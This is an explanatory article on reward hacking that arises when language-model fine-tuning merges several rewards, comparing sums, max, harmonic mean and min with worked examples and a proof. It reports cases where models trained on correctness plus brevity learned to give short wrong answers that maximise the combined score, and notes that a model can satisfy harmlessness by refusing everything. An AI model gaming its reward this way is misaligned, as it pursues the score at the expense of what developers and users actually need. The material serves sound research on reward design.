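# Combining conflicting rewards in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: max, min, harmonic mean and reward hacking

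## What is reward hacking when a model is trained on two rewards at once?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while what the developer cares about gets worse. Developers of language models now commonly score each response on several criteria, such as correctness, length and format, and merge the scores into one number because the training algorithm works with only one. Merging the scores can itself cause reward hacking, even when each separate score is sound.

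Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training for correctness alone, the model worked through the problem in 205 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and gave the right answer, 4. They trained another copy with one point for a right answer and one point for a response under 200 tokens. That copy wrote only an answer box containing a 1, which took 8 tokens and was wrong. Under the combined reward, both responses score one point, since the first is correct but slightly too long and the second gets only the point for brevity.

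### From a prompt to an update

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy. Fine-tuning repeatedly takes a prompt, samples several responses from the policy, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring responses more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, reports that each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 sampled responses each, and that the run lasted 10,400 steps. The model had no worked solutions to imitate and learned only from the scores that programs gave its responses.

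One such score is a reward signal. DeepSeek turned its scores into updates with GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The comparison gives every response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly 0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and 0.9. The half-credit response has a positive reward, but training makes it slightly less likely because the rest of the group did better on average. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and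 the model would learn nothing from the group.

With several reward signals, the developer has to choose a function f that combines them into one number. Here, "aggregate" refers to both the function and the number. The simplest choice is a sum. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek added an accuracy reward and a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags, with equal weight. Usually one signal represents the task itself (the primary reward) and the others represent other desirable properties (auxiliary rewards).

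Imagine four responses to the remainder question, scored first on correctness alone and then on the sum of correctness and brevity.

| Response | Correct | Under 200 tokens | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Long, wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

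When correctness is the only reward, GRPO strongly reinforces the right answer and discourages the guesses. When a point for brevity is added, GRPO reinforces each of the two guesses exactly as much as the right answer, because it uses only the total reward, which doesn't show which point a response earned. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. For example, the score profiles [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] produce the same number under equal weights.

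### What counts as hacking

None of this is a fault until someone says what the training was for. The true reward is the criterion by which the developer would judge the result, and training never has direct access to it. Write J(π) for the average aggregate that a policy π earns, and T(π) for its average true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

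J(π) < J(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ improves the training reward and makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, all equally valuable to the owner. Suppose the robot earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. The pair of rewards is hackable because they rank these two plans in opposite orders. If the training reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. If the robot can act at random, a reversal is possible again. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both measures, while one that cleans only the kitchen every day scores 0 in training and is worth 1 to the owner.

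Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Language models do randomise, so practically any aggregate that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, and they point out that the existence of policies the two rewards rank in opposite orders does not guarantee that training will reach them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change, even if doing so would bring a high true reward.

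Li and colleagues consider only whether the policies that maximise the aggregate can be improved on. They say an aggregate exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that maximises it, some other policy has a strictly lower aggregate but a strictly higher true reward.

The word "every" and the strict inequalities matter when policies tie. Suppose the true reward is correctness, and no response to a certain prompt can be both correct and short. Long reasoning always gives the correct answer, while a bare guess is always short and always wrong, so both earn an aggregate reward of 1. Always reasoning is then one of the policies that maximise the aggregate, and no policy has a higher true reward, so this is not multi-reward hacking, even though training might still settle on guessing. If reasoning instead succeeds only nine times in ten, it earns 0.9 on average, and guessing becomes the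 only maximiser. This is multi-reward hacking, because guessing has a true reward of 0 when 0.9 was available.

Whether a policy is reward hacking also depends on the true reward. Suppose a developer really values brevity at 0.4 and correctness at 0.6, and reasoning succeeds only half the time. Reasoning is then worth 0.3 on average to this developer, and a short wrong answer is worth 0.4. A policy that guesses is odd, but it is not reward hacking, because guessing scores higher on the true reward.

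*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, as optimisation that leaves the new policy earning less true reward than the base policy did. With correctness as the true reward, the brevity run of Li and colleagues would not count as reward hacking, because the model's accuracy on fresh problems rose from 7% before training to about 12%. (Its early responses averaged 479 tokens under a 512-token cap, so many were probably cut off.) But training on correctness alone reached 31%, so the verdict depends on whether the brevity run is compared with its starting point or with what the same training could have achieved. The second comparison seems more useful for a developer choosing an aggregate.

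### Two kinds of conflict

Rewards can conflict because no response satisfies both of them. Li and colleagues created this conflict in programming by adding a reward for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, on problems where no correct program was that fast. In mathematics, they made the rewards nearly incompatible by rewarding negative final answers, since the correct answer was negative on only about 5% of the problems. This undesirable reward imitates a flaw in a grading program. When no response can satisfy both rewards, no aggregate can obtain both. The choice of aggregate only determines which reward the policy obtains, or what mixture of the two.

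In the other kind of conflict, a model can earn both rewards, but one is much easier to earn. For example, short correct answers to the mathematics problems exist, and the untrained Qwen3-1.7B produced them 0.6% of the time. Brevity is the easier reward because a policy can learn to be brief every time without solving anything, while no amount of training made this model correct every time. This is true even though brevity was rarer than correctness before training, when only 2.4% of the model's responses were under 200 tokens. The same pattern is plausible for the goals that *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) lists as competing in language models, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply that is both usually exists, but a model can be harmless without any skill by refusing.

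An easy auxiliary reward can be harmless. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on an equal-weight sum of accuracy and format rewards, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using reasoning tags barely interferes with solving a problem correctly. The format reward also soon stops affecting training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, reports that this reward typically reached its maximum within about 60 steps in one attempt, Open-Reasoner-Zero. Once nearly every response in a group earns the format point, the point raises the group mean by about as much as it raises each response's reward, so it cancels out of the advantage. A brevity reward, by contrast, can do damage because it discourages the tokens in which the model reasons.

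A length penalty caused similar trouble in *OrderGrad* (2026). Its GRPO baseline received 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with length up to a maximum of 0.2, and ended with poor performance and collapsed outputs. This is a little surprising, because a correct response of the maximum length still scored 0.8 and a wrong one could never score above 0. Leaving lucky guesses aside, reasoning therefore scored higher on average than a short wrong answer on any problem that the model could solve more than one time in five. A collapse on those problems would not be multi-reward hacking as Li and colleagues define it, since the best policy under the aggregate reward was a good one and training failed to reach it.

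### Sound signals, unsound total

Most of the literature on reward hacking is about a single imperfect score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the problem as a gap between the true objective and the proxy used in its place. A reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, may reward an authoritative tone. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a proof. The natural remedy is to repair the score or rely on it less. DeepSeek relied on it less when training R1. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to hacking, and in the last stage of training it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

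Yuan and colleagues argue that a model trained on two or more rewards can hack them even when each is measured correctly, for example by an accurate token counter and an accurate answer checker. In one mathematics run with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The gain came from responses that were wrong but well formatted and suitably short. By the end of training with equal weights, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 55.9% to 37.5%, while the plain average of its accuracy, format and length scores had risen from 46 to 75. The same recipe raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a weaker model with far less accuracy to lose, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

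This could also be called ordinary reward hacking, since nobody wants short wrong answers and a brevity signal that rewards them is arguably a bad signal. If the developer redefined the signal as "short and correct", the bare guess would indeed get no reward. But the redefined signal would no longer measure length alone. It would include the decision that brevity counts only in a correct answer, and the aggregate was supposed to decide how the two goals relate. The fault was in the rate at which the aggregate traded the goals off, which let one point of brevity make up for one point of correctness, so testing the token counter more thoroughly would never have revealed it. Letting one reward make up for another is called compensation, and aggregates differ greatly in how much of it they allow.

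## What do max, arithmetic mean, harmonic mean and min each favour when two rewards conflict?

Economists use social welfare functions to combine everyone's welfare into one number, which lets them rank tax reforms that make one household better off and another worse off. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) apply these functions to training by treating each reward signal as the welfare of one user. They note that an equally weighted sum ranks a policy that gives one user 10 and the other 0 above a policy that gives both users 4. In the same way, a high reward for brevity can compensate for a low reward for correctness, which is why short wrong answers scored well.

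### One formula from max to min

Max, min and the common averages all belong to one family, the power means. For two positive rewards a and b and an exponent p, the power mean is

M_p(a, b) = ((a^p + b^p) / 2)^(1/p).

The power mean of two rewards a and b with exponent p = 1 is the arithmetic mean, which ranks responses exactly as the sum of the rewards does. An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean, √(ab), as p approaches 0, so the geometric mean is used there. The result approaches the max as p goes to infinity and the min as p goes to negative infinity.

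| Aggregate | p | Value of (0.9, 0.1) | Value of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | ∞ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Min | −∞ | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The even pair scores 0.5 throughout, because any power mean of two equal numbers is that number. The uneven pair's score falls as p falls. It is higher than the even pair's under max, equal under the arithmetic mean, and lower under every aggregate with p below 1. Fan and colleagues point out that all power means with p below 1 satisfy what economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one should raise social welfare if the total stays the same and the gap narrows.

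Other functions could also run from max to min, but the power means are the only class of welfare functions that meets several standard axioms, including symmetry and independence of scale, according to Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) outlines the argument. An older result, the Debreu–Gorman theorem, narrows the candidates to functions built on a sum of powers or logarithms of the individual scores. Two further axioms, which require the aggregate to have the same units and scale as the scores, leave only the power means.

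A developer who prefers rewards of (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) needs a practical reason, for instance that a correct answer nobody will read to the end is about as useless as a readable wrong one. The moral case for equality does not apply to reward signals, because a poor household may have a claim to more welfare but a low brevity score wrongs nobody.

The symmetry axiom is also a stronger assumption for reward signals than for people. Li and colleagues call an aggregate symmetric if swapping the reward signals leaves its value unchanged, and every power mean in the table is symmetric. (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore always score the same, so in the remainder problem no choice of p can score the long right answer above the short wrong guess. The exponent only determines how those two responses compare with one that earns both points and one that earns neither.

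When each score is either 0 or 1, max gives 1 for at least one success, and the arithmetic mean gives 0.5 for one success and 1 for two. The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and min all give 1 for two successes and 0 otherwise, which Li and colleagues call the AND rule. These three differ only when the scores are graded. A model that Li and colleagues trained on the AND rule with a brevity reward still ended up giving nine-token answers.

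### How much the weaker reward counts

Suppose a response scores 0.9 on one reward and 0.1 on the other. How much is a small improvement in each worth? The derivative of the power mean answers this. For the reward a it is

∂M_p/∂a = ½ (a / M_p)^(p−1),

and the same expression with b in place of a holds for the other reward. Dividing one by the other gives the relative pull of the two rewards on the aggregate:

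(∂M_p/∂a) / (∂M_p/∂b) = (a/b)^(p−1).

In the example, a/b is 9. Under the arithmetic mean the ratio is 9 to the power 0, or 1, so a small gain on either reward counts the same. For the geometric mean the exponent in this formula is −1, so a small gain on the weaker reward counts nine times as much as the same gain on the stronger one. For the harmonic mean the exponent is −2 and the factor is 81. When p is above 1, a gain on the stronger reward counts more. At p = 2 it counts nine times as much, so a model that has begun to specialise gets most of its further reward from specialising more.

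GRPO never differentiates the aggregate, but the ratio predicts which of two similar responses will score higher. Under the harmonic mean, a response with rewards of 0.9 and 0.11 scores 0.196, while one with rewards of 1 and 0.1 scores 0.182. The first scores higher because gaining 0.01 on the weaker reward outweighs losing 0.1 on the stronger one.

Min and max, at the two ends of the family, each score a response on only one of its two rewards. Min uses the lower reward, so (0.9, 0.1) scores the same as (0.1, 0.1), and a response gains nothing from raising the reward that is already higher. Max uses the higher reward, so (0.9, 0.8) ties with (0.9, 0). Once a model reliably earns one reward under max, it has no incentive to earn the other.

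Engineers and economists both found ties under min awkward. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) adds 0.001 times the weighted sum of all criteria to a rule based on the worst criterion, mainly to break ties. The egalitarian rule that Fan and colleagues describe maximises the lowest welfare first, then the next lowest, and so on.

Min can be wasteful even with the ties broken. If a model can produce a response worth (0.3, 0.3) or one worth (0.9, 0.29), min selects the even pair, giving up 0.6 on one reward to gain 0.01 on the other. The harmonic mean scores the two responses 0.3 and 0.44, so it selects the uneven pair. Few developers would prefer the even pair unless 0.3 were a safety threshold. The main argument for the harmonic mean over min is that it weights the weaker reward heavily but still counts the stronger one.

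### Which compromise scores highest

An aggregate can only select among the responses a model is able to produce. The frontier is the set of reward pairs at which one reward can rise only if the other falls. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the equivalent for whole policies, the Pareto front, as the policies that no other policy matches or beats on every objective. A convenient set of frontiers for working out examples is

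a^q + b^q = 1,

where q is a positive number that sets the shape.

With q = 2, the frontier is a quarter circle that curves away from the origin, and an even compromise gets about 0.71 of each reward. We would expect roughly this if a model's long answers contain padding that it can cut without harm. With q = 1, the frontier is a straight line, and an even compromise gets 0.5 of each. With q = 0.5, the frontier curves towards the origin, and an even compromise gets only 0.25 of each. This might happen if half-finished reasoning is too long to count as brief but too short to reach the right answer.

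Substituting u = a^q and v = b^q turns the frontier into the straight line u + v = 1 and a^p + b^p into u^r + v^r, where r = p/q. For positive p, the power mean is highest where u^r + v^r is highest. If r is below 1, each term has diminishing returns, so the sum peaks at the even split. If r is above 1, each term has increasing returns, so the sum peaks where u or v is 1. If r is 1, the sum is constant along the frontier. For negative p, the power mean is highest where the sum is lowest. Since r is also negative, the sum is lowest at the even split and grows without limit towards the extremes. The geometric mean depends on the product uv, which also peaks at the even split.

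So the even split scores highest if p is below q, the extremes score highest if p is above q, and all points score the same if p equals q. The scores at the extremes and the even split are as follows.

| Aggregate | Either extreme | Even split, q = 2 | Even split, q = 1 | Even split, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean, harmonic mean or min | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

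Max leads to an extreme on all three frontiers, while the conservative aggregates and the geometric mean lead to the even split on all three. The result for the arithmetic mean, or a plain sum, depends on the frontier's shape. A sum gives a balanced result when compromise sacrifices little of either reward. When compromise sacrifices a lot, the sum favours the extremes, with one reward at its maximum and the other at zero. A developer can therefore get good results from summed rewards for years and then see them fail badly on one pair of goals whose frontier has a different shape.

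Adjusting the weights does not help in the last case. On the frontier with q = 0.5, a weighted sum equals wu² + (1 − w)(1 − u)². This curve opens upwards, so its highest point is at one end, and the weight w only determines which end. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the geometric reason. All reward pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means pushing this line outwards for as long as it still touches an achievable pair, and on a frontier that sags inwards the last contact is always at an end. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard terms, calling a point on the frontier supported if it maximises some weighted sum and unsupported if it maximises none.

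Frommann shows the effect in engineering design by minimising two costs with 99 different weights from 0.01 to 0.99. Because lower costs are better, the weighted sum has trouble when the frontier bulges away from the origin. On such a frontier, the balanced design has a cost of about 0.56 on each criterion, or 1.12 in total, while the designs at the two ends have a total of 1. The weighted sum selected only the ends. Minimising the larger of the two weighted costs, which is the counterpart of min for rewards, reached designs in between, and so did a geometric mean of desirability scores.

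The frontier rule also explains why, as Kim and colleagues warn, a small change in p can produce a very different policy. On the frontier with q = 0.5, moving p from 0.49 to 0.51 shifts the best response from (0.25, 0.25) to (1, 0) or (0, 1). A developer rarely knows the shape of the frontier before training, and so can rarely be sure that a small positive p is below q. An exponent of zero or below always favours the balanced response on this family of frontiers, because q is always positive.

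### How far a high score can compensate for a low one

An aggregate can have a balanced optimum without being conservative. The geometric mean selects the even split on every frontier above, but outside such frontiers a large enough reward can still make up for a tiny one. An aggregate is conservative when a fixed low score on one reward limits it, however high the other reward is.

Let b be the weaker reward and let p be negative. Because a^p is positive, (a^p + b^p)/2 is always greater than b^p/2. Raising both sides to the power 1/p, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

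M_p(a, b) < 2^(−1/p) · b.

The harmonic mean of two positive rewards is always less than twice the weaker one, however large the stronger one becomes. For the power mean with p = −2, the bound is about 1.41 times the weaker reward, and as p goes to minus infinity the multiplier approaches 1, which gives min. The geometric mean has no such upper bound. The pair (0.01, 10,000) has a geometric mean of 10, the same as scoring 10 on both rewards, while its harmonic mean is about 0.02.

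When the weaker reward falls, the stronger one must rise by more to keep the harmonic mean unchanged, and sometimes no rise is enough, because the harmonic mean of two positive rewards is always less than twice the smaller one. For example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18. If the weaker reward slips to 0.09, the harmonic mean must stay below 0.18, however high the other reward goes. A developer can therefore infer a minimum for both rewards from their harmonic mean. A harmonic mean of 0.6 implies that both rewards are above 0.3, or at least about 0.43 if neither can exceed 1. An arithmetic mean of 0.6 is compatible with rewards of 1.2 and 0.

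For positive p, the inequality implies that M_p(a, b) is at least 2^(−1/p) · a, where a is the stronger reward, even if b is zero. With the arithmetic mean (p = 1), a model that scores zero on one goal therefore still gets half its reward for the other, and a higher p increases that fraction.

A negative exponent close to zero hardly constrains the mean. At p = −0.1, the ceiling is 1,024 times the weaker reward. Kim and colleagues look for a small set of policies that is nearly optimal for every p from minus infinity to 1. They use the same arithmetic to choose their algorithm's starting exponent, p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of rewards and α is the required fraction of the optimum. For two rewards and α = 0.9, this is about −6.6, where the ceiling factor is 1/0.9. A policy that is optimal at this exponent earns at least 90% of the best achievable min, so lowering p further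 can improve the min only slightly.

Adding rewards weakens the protection. With K rewards, the factor becomes K^(−1/p), and the harmonic mean can approach K times the lowest score. For example, nine perfect scores and one score of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.53, which looks like a moderately good response. Giving the lower reward a small weight has a similar effect. If its weight in a weighted harmonic mean is 0.1, the ceiling rises to ten times that reward. A developer who gives an auxiliary reward a small weight because it seems minor therefore also removes most of its ability to hold down the combined score. In both cases, min still never exceeds the lowest reward.

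### Zero points and units

If DeepSeek's R1-Zero had received 5 points for a failed format check and 6 for a successful one, instead of 0 and 1, training with GRPO would have had the same result, because the extra 5 points cancel out of the advantage. Constants like this don't matter when developers add rewards together, but they can change what the model learns when the rewards are combined with a harmonic mean.

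Adding the same positive constant to every reward can change which response the harmonic mean favours. For the reward pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2), the harmonic means are 0.18 and 0.27, so the second pair wins. Adding 1 to every reward gives (1.9, 1.1) and (1.4, 1.2), with harmonic means of 1.39 and 1.29, so the first pair wins. This happens because the harmonic mean of two rewards equals A − d²/A, where A is their arithmetic mean and d is half the gap between them. The constant increases A but leaves d unchanged, so the penalty for unevenness, d²/A, shrinks (from 0.32 to 0.11 for the first pair). With a large enough constant, the harmonic mean ranks responses almost as the arithmetic mean does.

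The harmonic mean only makes sense for positive rewards, and many training rewards are penalties, so a developer may have to add a constant to make them positive. The harmonic mean of 1 and −0.9 is −18, but if the second reward falls to −1.1, the mean jumps to +22. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all rewards lie between two positive bounds. If a developer shifts penalties upwards to meet that condition, the size of the shift determines how conservative the aggregate is, even though it doesn't appear in the formula.

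Changing the unit of one reward can change which pair of rewards ranks higher. If a grader switches from a 1-point scale to a 10-point scale for the second reward, the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2) become (0.9, 1) and (0.4, 2). Max, the arithmetic mean, the harmonic mean and min all reverse their ranking of the two pairs. Only the geometric mean keeps its ranking, because the change multiplies every geometric mean by √10. Fan and colleagues list this as a practical advantage of the geometric mean, since nobody needs to tune the relative scales of the rewards.

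Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, has worked out which aggregates are robust to which changes. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) compare adding separate constants to people's utilities with measuring them in separate currencies, and show that under mild conditions the sum is essentially the only fair rule that survives the separate constants. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, collect the results for the whole power-mean family. Together with the point about the geometric mean, they give this picture:

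| Change to the scores | Power means whose ranking never changes |
|---|---|
| One positive multiplier for both rewards | All |
| One constant and one multiplier for both rewards | Max, arithmetic mean, min |
| A separate constant for each reward, one multiplier for both | Arithmetic mean |
| Any increasing transformation, the same for both rewards | Max, min |
| A separate multiplier for each reward | Geometric mean |
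| A separate constant and a separate multiplier for each reward | None |

The last row describes the normal situation in fine-tuning. One reward may come from a unit test and the other from a reward model whose outputs have no natural zero or unit, and the two scales are unrelated. The ranking from any power mean then depends on arbitrary choices, so somebody has to decide what a zero and a point mean for each reward. Min has the same problem. It is robust if the same transformation applies to both rewards, but it has to compare the two scores to find the lower one, and that comparison is meaningless if the scales are unrelated.

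*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a weighted power mean as the reward for fine-tuning language models. It combined an answer's similarity to a reference answer with three measures of influence: prompt on reasoning, prompt on answer, and reasoning on answer. All four lay between 0 and 1, but similarity was typically the highest, so raising the exponent p shifted training from the influence measures towards accuracy. A very negative p would have protected whichever signal tended to be smallest, whether or not it needed protecting. The default was p = 0.2 with a weight of 0.7 on similarity, which makes the power mean far stricter than a sum with the same weights. An answer with perfect similarity and zeros on the other three measures scores 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, instead of 0.7. One with zero similarity and perfect scores on the other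 three gets 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, instead of 0.3.

### One response or the average of many

So far the aggregate has applied to a single response, but it could also apply to a policy's average rewards. A policy might answer half the time with a long correct solution, earning (1, 0), and half the time with a short wrong guess, earning (0, 1). Min gives each response 0, so the average aggregate is 0, but the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.5, and their min is 0.5. Max gives each response 1, but the max of the average rewards is 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 0.5 either way.

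Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the standard names for the two orders of aggregating and averaging. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the function f to each outcome and then averages, E[f(R)]. Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages first, f(E[R]). The two are equal for every weighted sum, because a linear function commutes with the expectation (*AETDICE*, 2026). For concave aggregates, which include every power mean with p up to 1, E[f(R)] is never higher than f(E[R]), by Jensen's inequality. Li and colleagues define their aggregate per response, as does a developer who computes one number for each response and passes it to GRPO.

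Averaging each reward over responses before combining them hides whether the same response earned both. Suppose a policy gives a short correct answer 40% of the time and a long wrong one otherwise. Its average rewards are 0.4 and 0.4, so min applied to the averages ranks it below the alternating policy, which never satisfies both goals in one response. Min applied to each response and then averaged scores the two policies 0.4 and 0. Fan and colleagues choose the per-outcome version because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and only looks fair over many.

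Whether the rule is applied to average rewards or to each response also changes the frontier. A policy that randomises between two responses has average rewards on the straight line between them, so randomising can fill in any part of the frontier that curves inward. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) relies on this in treating the set of average rewards achievable by randomised policies as convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On the frontier with q = 0.5, the best even response is worth (0.25, 0.25), but a coin flip between the extremes averages (0.5, 0.5). Min therefore favours the coin flip when applied to averages and the even response when applied to each response.

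This seems to contradict the claim in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights miss the inward-sagging parts of the frontier, since language models randomise and their frontier of averages should have no such parts. Both can be true, because the convexity result concerns the set of all policies, while a particular network after a particular amount of training may reach only some of them, which can leave a sag. The frontier for individual responses can also sag, because two texts can't be mixed into one that is midway between them in both length and correctness. Even without a sag, a weighted sum would give little control over the balance between the two rewards. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the frontier of averages lies on the boundary of a polytope, a shape with flat faces and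 corners, and that only mixtures of the policies at the two ends of an edge reach the points along it. A weighted sum is highest at a corner, or equally high along a whole edge, so it never singles out a mixture.

One advantage of training on averages is that a correct but long response still earns credit, whereas the per-response harmonic mean would give it nothing. This is because the model in effect trains on a sum whose weights shift as it learns. If the current average rewards are A and B, a small change in the policy alters M_p(A, B) by a weighted sum of the changes in A and B, with the weights in the ratio (A/B)^(p−1). At an average correctness of 0.3 and an average brevity of 0.9, the harmonic mean weights correctness nine times as heavily as brevity.

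When rewards accumulate over many steps, computation is another reason to average each reward before combining them. Fan and colleagues prove that it is intractable in general to find a policy whose expected geometric mean per episode is even close to the maximum, because the problem is at least as hard as dividing indivisible goods among people. There is, however, an efficient method for maximising the geometric mean of average rewards. The intractability does not arise in the same way for a language model that receives all its scores once, at the end of a response, because the combined score is then an ordinary reward.

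Mertens and colleagues tie the choice to how often the outcome repeats for the person who cares about it. A company that edits thousands of videos a day can reasonably judge a policy by its average power use and delay. A patient undergoes a treatment once and doesn't benefit from a good average over other patients. They add that a single problem can involve both concerns, as when a worker handling toxic substances has to avoid both a dangerous dose today and a harmful total over several months. Correctness and brevity can also involve both, since a user who asks one question needs that answer to be right, while the company serving the model pays for its average length.

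## Why does a policy abandon the harder goal under a sum or a max?

The frontier examples assumed that a model could produce each response on demand. In practice, a model can reliably write a short answer but not a correct one. Under a sum or a max, this difference can be enough to make training favour guessing, even if the developer cares almost entirely about correctness.

### A model with two ways of responding

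Li and colleagues show this with a simplified model of training on a single prompt. The policy can guess, which favours brevity (the auxiliary reward), or reason, which favours correctness (the primary reward). It also has a null action that earns neither reward.

Two numbers describe the task. The compatibility η (eta) is the probability that a response earns both rewards, and is assumed to be the same for guessing and reasoning. The primary success rate ρ (rho) is the probability that reasoning earns the correctness reward when it doesn't earn both. A guess that doesn't earn both rewards always earns the brevity reward.

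| Outcome | Guess | Reason | Guess, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 | Reason, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brevity only | 1 − η | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correctness only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) | 0 | 0.09 |

With these values, reasoning gives the right answer 91% of the time, and guessing gives it 10% of the time. Suppose the true reward is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity. The average scores are as follows, where the half-sum is the sum divided by two.

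| Score | Guess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Half-sum | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505 |
| Max | 1 | 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91 |
| True reward | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.83 |

Guessing scores higher than reasoning under both the sum and the max, although the developer values reasoning more than four times as much. A guess earns 1.1 points on average and reasoning earns 1.01. The 0.09-point gap comes entirely from the 9% of reasoned responses that earn nothing.

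For any symmetric aggregate f, guessing leads reasoning by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)).

The first two factors give the probability that reasoning yields neither reward, and the last is the reward for a single success. The lead shrinks as reasoning becomes more reliable but is still positive at ρ = 0.99.

As before, this is reward hacking only if the true reward favours reasoning. If the developer gives correctness a weight of w_P and brevity a smaller weight of w_A, that requires ρw_P > w_A. With the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4, reasoning has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time.

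### From a higher average to a takeover

A higher average score for guessing doesn't by itself show that GRPO will end up there, since the policy might start out reasoning nearly every time. Li and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the probability of guessing approaches 1 from any starting point, under these conditions:

- The aggregate is symmetric and never falls when a reward signal rises.
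- One success pays more than none, so f(0, 0) is below f(0, 1).
- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- Each group has at least two responses, and every action starts with some probability, however small.
- Each update equals its average over all the groups that the policy might sample.

The half-sum meets the second condition because it gives 0 for no success and 0.5 for one. Max also meets it, with 0 and 1. Every power mean with a positive exponent p meets it, since it gives 2^(−1/p) for a single success, which is still positive at p = 0.1 (about 0.001). The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and min give 0 for a single success, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

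The proof starts by comparing guessing and reasoning on the same coin flips. The first coin lands heads with probability η, and on heads both actions earn both rewards. On tails, guessing earns one reward, and a second coin gives reasoning one reward with probability ρ. If reasoning earns that reward, the two scores are equal because the aggregate is symmetric; otherwise reasoning scores lower. So reasoning never scores higher than guessing on the same flips, and it sometimes scores lower.

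This carries over to GRPO's advantages because raising one response's reward never lowers its advantage if the other responses in the group stay fixed. The guess therefore has a higher average advantage than reasoning, whatever the policy currently does. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so once the policy has stopped taking the null action, the guess must have a positive average advantage and reasoning a negative one.

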